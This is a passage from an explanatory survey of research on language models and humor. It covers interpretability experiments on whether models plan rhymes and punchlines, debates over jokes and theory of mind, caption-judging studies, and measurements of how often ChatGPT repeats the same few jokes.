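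In the riddle, a model plans forward if a representation of "dogma" forms before the clue and causes the answer. It plans backward if that representation also causes the clue, "incontrovertibly true". Finishing a riddle that someone else began tests forward planning at most, because the clue is already there. It is a weak test even of that, because the answer is the next thing the model writes.

Cocchieri and colleagues tested models separately on answering a given riddle and on writing a whole riddle from a subject such as "dog". A riddle counted as valid, whether or not it was funny, if its answer began with the subject, was not simply derived from it (as "doggy" is) and matched the clue.

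| | Finished a given riddle | Wrote a valid riddle on a given subject |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| People | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.3% | 25.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 53.9% | 15.4% |

Llama and Phi-4 finished most of the riddles but rarely managed to write one. Some of their failures may not have been failures of planning, since models often broke the rule that the answer must begin with the subject. The two OpenAI models did about as well at writing riddles as at finishing them. But they reasoned in writing before they answered and could have listed possible punchlines there, so their scores are weak evidence of latent planning.

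Hanna and Ameisen suggest why models might learn to finish a text before they learn to plan one. During pre-training, a model predicts each word of a text and then receives the correct word, whatever it predicted. In the riddle, a model that could not have written the clue would still see it before having to predict "dogma". Training in which a model must continue from its own earlier words, as in some reinforcement learning, may put more pressure on it to plan.

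### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Rhyming couplets pose a simpler version of the same problem. The second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first, and researchers can check the rhyme automatically. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

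The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had trained a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as 30 million "features". Many features are active for one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. By tracing how features influence one another, they arrived at this account:

1. The end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with "it".
2. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit".
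3. The "rabbit" features strengthen features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features raise the probability of "rabbit".

Step 3 is backward planning, because a word that the model has not yet written affects the wording before it. The researchers then checked this account by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the rhyme changed only if they did this at the line break.

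They also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", planting "rabbit" produced "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The model wrote "hop and bounce" to set up "rabbit", just as the dog is described as incontrovertibly true to set up "dogma".

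The planting experiment shows that the model can work toward a word chosen for it, but not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their features miss some of the plans. They also say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

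In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the carrot couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, with a different tool. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", converted both versions of the description back into internal states, and added the difference between them to the model's own state. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd.

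The description also called the text a "recognizable joke template", but such descriptions often contain false details, and this one misquoted the couplet.

### Four sets of experiments

Outside researchers can't open up Claude, so they have looked for planning in models with public weights.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's average internal activity at the end of lines with a given rhyme, such as "-ight". They subtracted the average for one rhyme from the average for another to get a steering vector, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to the model's activity at a single token. Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B, one of Google's open models, wrote a second line ending in "sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed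 in a golden light".

The researchers then tested whether the earlier words in the second line had prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, which in this example leaves "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and had the model fill in the last word again. If the earlier words lead to the rhyme, the model should choose a word ending in "-ight" more often than chance would predict, even without the first line to rhyme with. All the models beat chance on their own lines, and they did about as well on lines written under steering. The steered lines matter because a topic can favor a rhyme on its own. For example, poems about the sky tend to mention light and night. Steering changes the rhyme while the first line, and so the topic, stays the same.

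Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning, their name for latent planning, is "a universal mechanism", present from 1 billion parameters up.

Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen3 family and found much weaker evidence of planning. They began with an easier task, asking models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest models always chose "a". In the larger model, features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, so the model was planning both forward and backward over a distance of one word.

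Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter version began its second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, it retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line and used it to choose the last word. When they replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with the 60% of the time it rhymed correctly without intervention. They then removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, and had the model finish each one while steering it toward the new rhyme. It did no better with the steered line, so the model had done little to fit the middle of that line to the new ending. The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the".

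Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information a model contains from the information it uses. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the larger models of all three families. They then ran a model on two first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied its internal activity from one run into the other at a single token. If the model relies on the information at that token, its rhyme should change.

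In Gemma-3-27B, copying at the line break changed the rhyme in 67% of runs. In the other 13 models it changed the rhyme in 7% or fewer, even where probes had found the rhyme at the line break. Copying at the last word of the first line worked far better in those models, changing the rhyme in 75% of runs for the largest Llama and 76% for the largest Qwen. These models apparently keep using the rhyme word itself rather than a plan stored at the line break.

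| | Models | Could researchers change the rhyme? | Did the earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the line break | Yes, in their examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Yes, at the first line's last word; at the line break, clearly only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | More than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | Partly, in the larger ones | Hardly, apart from short phrases |
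| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | They did not test this |

### Why the results differ

Whether a changed rhyme is evidence of planning depends on where researchers intervene. Steering at the last word of the first line may change the rhyme even if the model has no plan, so a change there is no evidence of one. A writer who only looks back at the first line when a rhyme is due would also choose a different rhyme if someone changed "fright" to "fear". The line break has no sound of its own, so a change there that alters the rhyme is better evidence that the model had prepared something before it began the second line. Only Claude and a few versions of Gemma meet that standard.

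Maar and colleagues can reply that steering also altered the earlier words, which would not happen if the model only looked back at the last moment. But in Gemma2 9B, they traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and these heads mostly affected the model's choices toward the end of the line. "Bathed in a golden light" is a similar phrase to "in the night". Both groups may therefore have found the same behavior, a model preparing the last few words of a line. Maar and colleagues count this as planning because the preparation is better than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen wanted to see the whole line adapt.

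The two groups' tests of the earlier words also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so only the second could supply the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, so the model could get the new rhyme from there even if the second line didn't help. That could hide a weak effect. However, a better-than-chance result doesn't mean that most lines lead to their rhymes.

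Some experiments on rhyme leave the model little to plan because the prompt already contains part of the line. In Ma and Rui's examples, it includes the first two or three words of the second line. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) gave two small models everything except the last word of a four-line verse. Changing the rhyme worked only at the final token of the prompt, and the same change at the line break had no effect. Jacopin first called that token "the planning site", after Anthropic's term, but withdrew the name in July 2026.

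Jacopin also tried steering Gemma 2 2B with differences between average activations, but this failed for all 20 groups of rhymes. A similar method used by Maar and colleagues worked in every model they tested. The two studies used quite different prompts, and nobody has yet explained the conflicting results. Failing to find planning with one tool is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't plan.

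### From rhymes to punchlines

A model can write a rhyming couplet without planning the rhyme. The first line fixes the sound, and the model can look back at it when it needs the last word, as Qwen seems to do. This doesn't work for the dogma riddle, because the clue is written before the answer. If the clue doesn't describe a word beginning with "dog", looking back won't help. Writing a riddle without notes requires more backward planning than writing a couplet, and models that can rhyme may still be unable to do it.

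The evidence from Claude applies best to jokes, because the words before the rhyme changed in meaning as well as in sound. It also answers part of the objection in *OpenMic*. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the line break, so a model that predicts one token at a time can still represent two possible endings at once. A joke needs one sentence with two readings, though, which the couplet doesn't test.

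Longer jokes need setups that prepare an event rather than a word. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for this kind of planning in 2,000 stories by four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They had GPT-6 Sol mark the main events and label each one by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes of a model's internal activity predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from how common each type was. But the text so far also hints at what will happen. The probes were clearly better than predictors that used only the text for the next event, but no better for later ones.

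Jung and colleagues then steered one of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B, toward or away from events that change relationships. At high strengths, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, but the stories got somewhat worse. The same method failed on Gemma-4-31B, even though probes had predicted the next event best in that model. These event categories are very broad, and knowing that a relationship is about to change is much less specific than knowing the punchline.

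Student research on puns has so far looked at how models finish them. Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a demonstration project for a course on how neural networks work internally, gave five Llama models 205 sentences to complete, such as "The tailor won his court case because he had an excellent ___". The pun is "suit", but every model wrote "lawyer". Across all the sentences, the share of pun endings rose from 16% for the model with 3 billion parameters to 41% for the one with 405 billion.

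The researchers then took 50 sentences that models usually completed literally and put two sentences in front of each. When those two ended in puns, the largest model completed 64% of the 50 with a pun, compared with 22% when they ended literally. For the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the difference was 2 percentage points. Larger models can evidently find many puns that they don't produce by default. But the setups came from other models and human editors, so the results don't show whether Llama could have written them. The researchers list the search for internal representations as a next step.

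A researcher could test this directly by copying the rabbit experiment. The model would write new riddles about cats without written reasoning, and the researcher would look for a representation of "cataract", the answer to the earlier riddle about a cat that blocks vision, just after "What do you call a cat that". The researcher would then replace that representation with one of "catalog". If the clue changed to something like "lists everything for sale", the model would be planning backward from the punchline, and the argument from word order would be right about that model. If only the answer changed, the model would be choosing punchlines to suit clues.

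### Good setups without latent planning

Until someone runs such a test, a good setup has several other possible explanations.

A model may produce a punchline from memory. Cocchieri and colleagues searched the web for each of their puns, had Gemini 1.5 Flash check the top ten results, and removed 20 puns that already existed. This makes recall less likely for the remaining 350, though ten search results can miss an old joke. The check also covers only the puns that people wrote for the dataset, not those that models wrote in the tests. Since the paper appeared in 2025, newer models may have trained on the dogma riddle, so it is no longer a safe test for them. A model reciting a memorized riddle might also represent "dogma" early, and that representation might help it recite the clue. It would then meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning without having worked out the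 joke, so the test needs new jokes as well as an intervention.

Templates explain less about how a language model writes jokes than about how JAPE, a rule-based riddle generator, does. A model that has learned the pattern "What do you call an X that Y?", or has just seen five examples of it in its prompt, can put the clue in the right place, but unlike JAPE it has no fixed procedure for finding a clue that fits the answer.

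A model can also find a working riddle by trying repeatedly instead of planning. If it succeeds by chance in 1 of every 20 tries on average, it will produce at least one working riddle in 60 tries about 95% of the time, so an evaluation has to count the failed attempts too.

The remaining explanation is that the model wrote out a plan before writing the joke. Dikhtiar, Viter and colleagues (2026) entered a system that works this way, Plan2joke, in the MWAHAHA contest and describe it in *Aba_team at SemEval-2026 Task 1*. A planner turns the contest's input into a structured plan for a pun, a piece of satire or an ironic joke, and a second step writes the joke from the input and the plan. The researchers trained the planner on inputs paired with plans, and the second step on inputs and plans paired with jokes. The second step already has the idea for the joke in its prompt when it writes the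 setup, so a good setup from Plan2joke is not evidence of latent planning.

Written plans help some models more than others. Cocchieri and colleagues had open models reason in writing instead of answering directly. Llama 3.3 70B improved substantially at both finishing and writing riddles, but smaller models tended to do better on the main measures when they answered directly. *HumorPlanSearch* (2025) reports a test with 13 human judges and nine topics, in which a system that plans its comic strategy scored 15.4% higher than a strong baseline on a measure that combines several kinds of rating. The system also revised its drafts, so planning may account for only part of the gain.

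A model's written plan doesn't always show how it arrived at a joke. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. A model could likewise choose "dogma" first and then write notes that appear to lead to it. But explicit planning is easier to check than latent planning because anyone can edit a written plan. If replacing "dogma" with "doggerel" in the notes changes the clue to "badly written verse", the notes were guiding the setup.

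## Predicting what the audience will think

A writer can plan a punchline carefully and still misjudge the audience. The dogma riddle doesn't work on a listener who never thinks of a pet, no matter how early the writer chose "dogma". So some people treat joke writing as a test of theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people think.

### The argument in four steps

*LaughBench*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes a short version of the argument. The poster considers new jokes that make people laugh a better sign of general intelligence than coding tasks, where a model can get far by remembering past problems. To make someone laugh, the poster writes, "you have to model their mind, anticipate a false inference they would make", and also avoid making that inference yourself. The part about other minds has four steps:

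1. A joke leads its audience to a false inference.
2. The writer has to foresee that inference.
3. Foreseeing it takes a model of the audience's mind.
4. So writing good jokes takes theory of mind.

The poster draws a broader conclusion, about intelligence in general, and has other reasons for it, such as the high IQs of professional comedians.

### Jokes that mislead nobody

Some jokes clearly lead people to a false inference. *From incoherence to mirth* covers four experiments on garden-path jokes, which encourage one interpretation and overturn it at the end. Readers found the joke endings less predictable and harder to grasp than ordinary endings to the same texts, and spent longer on the last word. The joke endings also produced a stronger N400, a brain response to words that are hard to fit into their context. These results are what we would expect if readers had settled on an interpretation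 and then had to revise it.

Some jokes are funny without misleading the reader first. In *HumorSkills*, Kim and Chilton (2026) asked young people to rate captions for pictures from Instagram. The highest-rated caption was "minecraft character looking ahh", for a photo of a bearded man with his head cropped to a square. ("Ahh" is slang for "ass", and people in the video game Minecraft have cubes for heads.) The caption is just an apt, rude comparison to a head the reader can already see.

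Misleading people requires some idea of what they will conclude, while a writer can surprise them by saying almost anything. A defender of the argument could reply that the comparison still surprises the reader, but a reader can be surprised without having believed something false.

Even a misleading joke does not need a writer who foresaw the mistake. The riddle program JAPE used templates to mislead children and had no model of a listener. Similarly, someone who misreads a shop sign and laughs can retell the mistake as a joke without having predicted it. To account for lucky jokes, the poster asks whether a model is funny more often than chance, but a good template misleads people reliably, so it would pass that test.

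### Using your own expectations

For language models, the hardest claim to defend is that predicting what an audience will infer requires a model of another mind. A language model learns from text written by a vast number of people, so its own expectations are a fair estimate of a reader's. It could look for an ending that it assigns a low probability but that still fits the setup, without representing a reader.

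He and colleagues' pun score is a small working example, since it separated puns from ordinary sentences with no listener anywhere in the calculation.

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott argued in *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?* that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had learned from language alone, so if it matches people on some task, a sophisticated grasp of language statistics must be enough for that task. He left open the objection that GPT-3 may have acquired something like theory of mind during training. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) gives his argument some support. The models in that study handled several kinds of indirect language although nobody had built representations of mental states into them, but they did poorly on humor.

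Theories of humor often explain joke comprehension partly by theory of mind. *Turing Jest* (Trott, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could understand one-line jokes from exposure to language alone. GPT-3 recognized and understood the jokes better than chance, so language statistics explain part of the ability. It still did worse than people, which could be because it lacks theory of mind or simply because it is a weak model by today's standards. Both the models and the people tended to mistake a surprising ending for a joke. Newer models explain jokes far better.

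A writer's expectations are a good guide to the audience's reaction only when the audience shares them. Suppose Ana hears that someone called Duke is coming to stay with her neighbor and assumes Duke is a man. Ben knows Duke is a Great Dane. The neighbor tells them that Duke is a lovely guest, but last time he drank from the toilet. Ana is startled, then realizes Duke is a dog and laughs, while Ben hears an ordinary remark about a pet.

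A writer who knows about the dog has the same expectations as Ben, and judged by those expectations the line isn't a joke. To see that it will work on Ana, the writer has to keep what she believes separate from what is true. Psychologists who study theory of mind treat this separation as central. Marjoram, Tansley and colleagues give the example that "Peter believes that it is raining" can be true on a dry day.

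Old jokes cause a similar problem. A model that knows the dogma riddle already expects the answer, so if it judged by its own expectations, it would conclude that the answer surprises nobody.

A model's expectations depend on its prompt. If the prompt mentions that Ana thinks Duke is a man, the model may predict a startled reaction because stories about mistaken people usually go that way. But a model that reliably predicted the reactions of new people with new mistakes would be keeping track of what they believe. Theory of mind seems to require nothing more, unless it also requires conscious experience or a particular mechanism.

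Language models have difficulty predicting beliefs reliably. In the classic false-belief task, a character in a story believes something the reader knows is wrong, and the reader has to predict what the character will do. A 2025 paper by Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues is about why trivial changes to this task make language models fail. A model that passes only the familiar version may have memorized the story without learning to follow a belief, just as a model that tells a familiar riddle may have memorized the riddle. Newer models may well handle such changes better.

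### Evidence from people

If jokes draw on theory of mind, people who struggle with it should also struggle with jokes. Earlier studies had linked schizophrenia to difficulty with theory of mind. In *A Theory of Mind investigation into the appreciation of visual jokes*, Marjoram, Tansley and colleagues (2005) showed 63 cartoons without captions to 20 people with schizophrenia and 20 healthy people of similar age and IQ. In 32 cartoons the joke was physical. The other 31 made sense only to someone who noticed that a character was ignorant, mistaken or deceived. In one of these, a man thinks somebody is pointing a gun at his back, but it is the end of a guitar.

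Participants explained each cartoon, and the researchers marked the explanation right or wrong.

| Group | Physical cartoons explained | Mental-state cartoons explained |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 28.2 of 32 (88%) | 22.6 of 31 (73%) |
| People with schizophrenia | 23.3 of 32 (73%) | 12.7 of 31 (41%) |

The gap between the groups was about twice as wide for the mental-state cartoons. That fits the theory, but those cartoons were harder for everybody, and Marjoram and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have been more sensitive to difficulty. The marking may also have widened the gap, because a right answer for a mental-state cartoon had to use words for mental states. A participant who got the joke but described it as "it's only a guitar" could have been marked wrong. The two groups found the cartoons about equally funny, though people may have given high ratings because the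 researchers had told them the cartoons were meant to be funny.

The study also tests whether people understand a character's mind, while the LaughBench argument is about predicting the audience's. Someone looking at the guitar cartoon can see the guitar from the start, but the man in the drawing makes a false inference. The skill readers use to follow a character's mistake may also help them foresee a reader's mistake when they write, but Marjoram and colleagues did not test that.

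Other research suggests that the need for theory of mind varies with the joke. Chan and Lavallee (2015), in *Temporo-parietal and fronto-parietal lobe contributions to theory of mind and executive control*, scanned people's brains as they took in three types of joke, built on ambiguity, exaggeration or a missing link that the listener has to infer. They associated brain regions involved in theory of mind with the missing-link type. Most brain regions do several things, so activity in one is only indirect evidence of a particular mental process, but the result doesn't support the idea that every joke requires theory of mind.

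*Investigating Humor in Social Interaction in People With Intellectual Disabilities*, a review, mentions a study in which people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome understood humor less well than typically developing people of the same age. But the researchers suggested that appreciation of humor was not associated with theory of mind.

Children usually begin to understand irony at five or six. Psychologists explain this late start by theory of mind, because the listener has to work out what the speaker believes about other people's beliefs. But producing irony, which is closer to writing jokes, may begin earlier. *Playing with Expectations*, an article on how humor develops, points to younger children who make everyday remarks that would count as ironic from an adult. These children may understand other minds better than laboratory tests can detect. If they don't, then people too can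 produce a kind of joke before they have the ability it is supposed to require.

### Telling a model who the audience is

The reply about Ana and Ben leads to a practical test of whether a language model can represent an audience. If it can, describing the audience to it should improve its predictions of what they will find funny.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, using *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. A model read a description of the cartoon and had to pick the better of two captions. In the main test, which Vural and colleagues later borrowed, one caption had ranked in the top 10 and the other around 1,000th. The researchers corrected mistakes in 23.5% of the machine-written cartoon descriptions, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of each caption by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning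 model, raised it to 76%. A humor expert judged that more than 85% of these explanations captured the joke, so the remaining errors were probably more about taste than comprehension.

To teach four of the models about taste, Zhou and colleagues told them to adopt a persona, such as a typical reader of *The New Yorker*.

| Model | No persona | *New Yorker* audience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 71.3% |
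| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47.0% | 61.5% |
| o3-mini | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Most of these scores come from 200 pairs, so each could be off by six or seven points either way, but they show no consistent gain. GPT-4o's best score, 76.5%, came when playing a female lawyer. The personas hardly changed its choices, and the computer science PhD student persona agreed with the others 88% of the time.

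Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples, worked much better. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests, labeled with the readers' choices, and tested it on 100 other contests. They also tested five well-known experts on 50 of those contests.

| Judge | Top 10 vs. about 1,000th | 30s vs. 300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona | 71.3% | 56.2% |
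| GPT-4o fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned, with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Average expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Bob Mankoff, the best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The experts judged too few pairs to show whether the best model or their majority vote performs better, but the model clearly performed within the experts' range.

Zhou and colleagues interpreted the personas' failure as a sign of a fundamental defect in how models understand the tastes of groups. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a persona prompt is a short description and the fine-tuned model had thousands of examples. Every prompt in the persona test also included five example pairs from the contest, so even the model without a persona had some information about the crowd. People may not do well from a description either, since 21 students scored 55% on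 a similar test by Vural and colleagues. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models from 2024 and early 2025 could adjust to an audience just because the prompt named it.

The fine-tuned model learned one crowd's taste from that crowd's votes. The study gives no evidence that it could judge for another crowd without new votes, and Zhou and colleagues call collecting such data for every culture and taste "prohibitively difficult". Loakman and colleagues call humor tailored to its audience an essential focus for future research, and *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, subtitled "Humor Is an Audience", describes a joke-writing system built around a model of preferences.

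### Captions for Gen Z

Kim and Chilton tested writing rather than judging, for an audience of Gen Z, the generation born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Their system splits the work into separate skills:

- GPT-4o describes the picture in detail and looks for anything odd or funny in it.
- It then invents conflicts from Gen Z life, at work, in school or in relationships, that resemble the picture.
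- A version of the older GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 80 popular Instagram captions, writes 15 captions about the picture itself and 15 about the conflicts.
- Another model, acting as an expert on Gen Z humor, picks the best five of the 30.

For a photo of a worker hosing down a demolition site, the system wrote "Me mopping up my last relationship".

In the main study, 32 people rated the captions from 1 to 5 without knowing that a machine had written some of them. The system's captions averaged 2.27, compared with 2.06 for GPT-4o alone and 2.35 for the five most popular human captions for each picture. The gap between the system's captions and the human ones was small and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), but it may well be real. All three averages were below 3, which meant "somewhat funny".

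Kim and Chilton then tested the system on pictures that hadn't been chosen for being odd. It beat GPT-4o by 2.19 to 1.90 on everyday photos and by 2.18 to 2.00 on museum art. Its caption for an abstract painting of colored lines was "how your charger looks when you leave for 5 seconds".

It is unclear how much of the gain came from understanding the audience. The system chose the best five of 30 captions, while GPT-4o had only a simple prompt, and Kim and Chilton did not test the skills separately. They also had no older raters, who might also have preferred the system's captions to GPT-4o's. In the main study, 17 of the 32 raters did not give their age, so the share who were Gen Z is uncertain. The "minecraft" caption looks like a joke for insiders, but the system got its slang from 80 examples of what that audience had already upvoted.

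### A table of ratings and a stranger

Suppose one joke writer, Tess, has a table of how a large crowd rated thousands of jokes, and writes more like the ones that did well. Another, Noor, can talk to a stranger for five minutes and then predict whether a particular new joke will make that stranger laugh. Tess's jokes will probably get higher ratings from a crowd, but Noor seems to have much more theory of mind.

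A program can predict which jokes a person will find funny without any information about what anyone believes. *Making sense of recommendations*, by Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, reports experiments in which a program did this better than strangers, friends and family, including people's own partners. According to Valley News (2016), the program used 454 people's ratings to work out how anyone's ratings of four jokes relate to their ratings of the rest. If people who liked two of the four mostly disliked a fifth joke, it would predict that a newcomer who liked those two would dislike the fifth as well.

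With a detailed enough table, Tess can also predict whether a stranger will laugh, as long as other people have rated the joke. She has trouble when the joke or the listener's belief is new. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned model can handle new jokes, since it ranked captions for cartoons it had not trained on. But no table records that Ana has believed since this afternoon that Duke is a man. Noor could learn that by talking to her, and would then know that the line about the toilet will make Ana laugh but not Ben.

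Most tests of machine-written jokes average the ratings of a crowd, which rewards Tess's skill. *LaughBench* instead relies on one reader. No model had made that reader laugh, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable, released by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, occasionally got a smile. That is weak evidence about theory of mind, because one person's reactions are unstable. Rosenbusch, in *How well can psychological science predict laughter?*, reports that statistical predictions of people's joke ratings were more accurate than predictions based on the same people's earlier ratings. Asking models for jokes may also make them less funny, since one commenter on *LaughBench* finds them funnier when they slip a witty line into ordinary writing.

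A more informative test would use two listeners who believe different things. The model would write a joke for each, and both listeners would rate both jokes. If each listener prefers the joke written for them, over many pairs with new people and new beliefs, the model is tracking what each listener thinks, even if none of the jokes is very good.

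## Original jokes and repeated jokes

Predicting how a listener will react to a joke and inventing a joke are separate abilities. A writer can know exactly which joke will make a listener laugh and still have copied it from a book. People often complain that language models can't invent jokes and only repeat other people's.

### Copies, templates and new jokes

The philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Someone who thinks up an old pun without having heard it is creative only in the psychological sense. A joke writer can also copy a joke outright or put new words into an old one.

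| Kind | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field." | ChatGPT told this one often, and it is all over the web |
| Filled template | "Why did the duck cross the playground? To get to the other slide." | ChatGPT probably swapped a duck into a joke about a chicken |
| New to its writer | JAPE's riddle about the woolly jumper | The program had no stored jokes, but a joke book already had the riddle |
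| New to the world | The dogma riddle | Its writers searched for an earlier version and found none |

These kinds overlap. The dogma riddle is new as far as anyone knows, but like the other 349 puns in its collection, it fills the template "What do you call an X that Y?" It is also easy to write a new joke if it doesn't have to be funny. *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?* asked leading models for ten original jokes each and judged the results really bad. One, which may well be new, was about a chemical element that exists only on Mondays and so belongs on "the weakly table".

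Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a model copied a joke or came up with it independently, because they rarely know what was in its training text. In some cases, long, distinctive wording shows that the joke was copied. When a writer for Mind Matters (2024) asked a model for one-liners with a twist at the end, it produced Groucho Marx's line about shooting an elephant in his pajamas and another by the comedian Mitch Hedberg, both unlikely to be reproduced by chance. A short pun such as "two-tired", for a bicycle that falls over, is harder to judge because many people could think of it on their own.

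### A thousand requests for a joke

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Jentzsch and Kersting asked it for a joke a thousand times (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023). They used ten wordings, such as "Can you tell me a joke, please?", and opened a new conversation for each request. One wording sometimes produced several jokes at once, so they collected 1,008. With slight rewordings of the same pun counted as one joke, 25 jokes made up over 90% of the total. All 25 were already on the web in the same wording. The most common were about a scarecrow that wins an award for being outstanding in its field (140 times), a tomato that turns red because it saw the salad dressing (122), a math book with too many problems (121), and scientists who don't trust atoms because they make up everything (119).

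A count of 25 doesn't reflect how unevenly ChatGPT used them. The effective number of distinct jokes does:

*D* = 1 / Σ *pᵢ*²

Here *pᵢ* is joke *i*'s share of the output. The sum is the chance that two jokes drawn at random are the same. If a writer tells ten jokes equally often, *D* is 10. If one joke makes up half the output and two others make up a quarter each, *D* is 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7.

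If the 25 jokes had shared 90% of ChatGPT's output evenly, each would have had a 3.6% share, the squares of the shares would add up to 25 × 0.036² = 0.0324, and *D* would be about 31. This is above 25 because the other 10% of the output adds variety. With the real counts, *D* is only 13, so two people who each asked ChatGPT for a joke had about a 1 in 13 chance of hearing the same one. If ChatGPT had only about three jokes, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later complained, *D* would be 3 or less.

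Jentzsch and Kersting first suspected that OpenAI had given ChatGPT a fixed list of jokes. They gave up that idea partly because a program picking at random from a list would use the jokes about equally often, and ChatGPT did not. They thought it more likely that the model had memorized the jokes in training.

About half of the remaining jokes were altered versions of the common ones, and some alterations lost the pun. In one ChatGPT joke, a man puts his watch in the blender to make time fly, and in another, a man puts his money there to make liquid assets. A third mixed the two, so that the man puts his money in the blender to make time fly. The results were more varied when Jentzsch and Kersting asked for jokes on particular topics. The joke about a physics student who broke up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry nearly works, but the one about a machine learning algorithm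 that crosses the road "to get to the other side of the training data set" doesn't.

They also tested whether ChatGPT could explain and recognize jokes. It explained 23 of the 25 jokes correctly. But when they rewrote the jokes as single statements instead of questions and answers, keeping the puns intact, it recognized fewer than half as jokes. It also made up an explanation for one of its own failed jokes, in which a cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". ChatGPT evidently knew question-and-answer puns well but had a narrow idea of what else could be a joke.

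Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke, not a new one, so their test does not show that it was unable to write a new joke. Most people would answer that request from memory too. In *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, Elson (2025) quotes the entertainer Rudi Carrell, who held that you can only pull a joke out of your sleeve if you put it there first. If a thousand strangers each told one joke, some jokes would be repeated too, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

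No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a 2026 model either, and *HumorGen*, from 2026, still cites the 2023 count. Observations since then have been smaller. *The Last Laugh*, another LessWrong post, from January 2024, reports that GPT-4 told the one about the atoms when asked to create the single funniest joke it could. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model answering "Tell me a joke about cars" five times with the same joke, about a car that got a flat tire from a fork in the road. Five requests for a joke about drinking all produced the atoms joke, this time set in a bar. *PRISM*, from October 2026, still describes models that return to a few familiar outputs after post-training, but it isn't about jokes. The problem has probably not gone away, but it is unclear whether a current model's *D* is nearer 3 or 300.

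### Why post-training narrows the output

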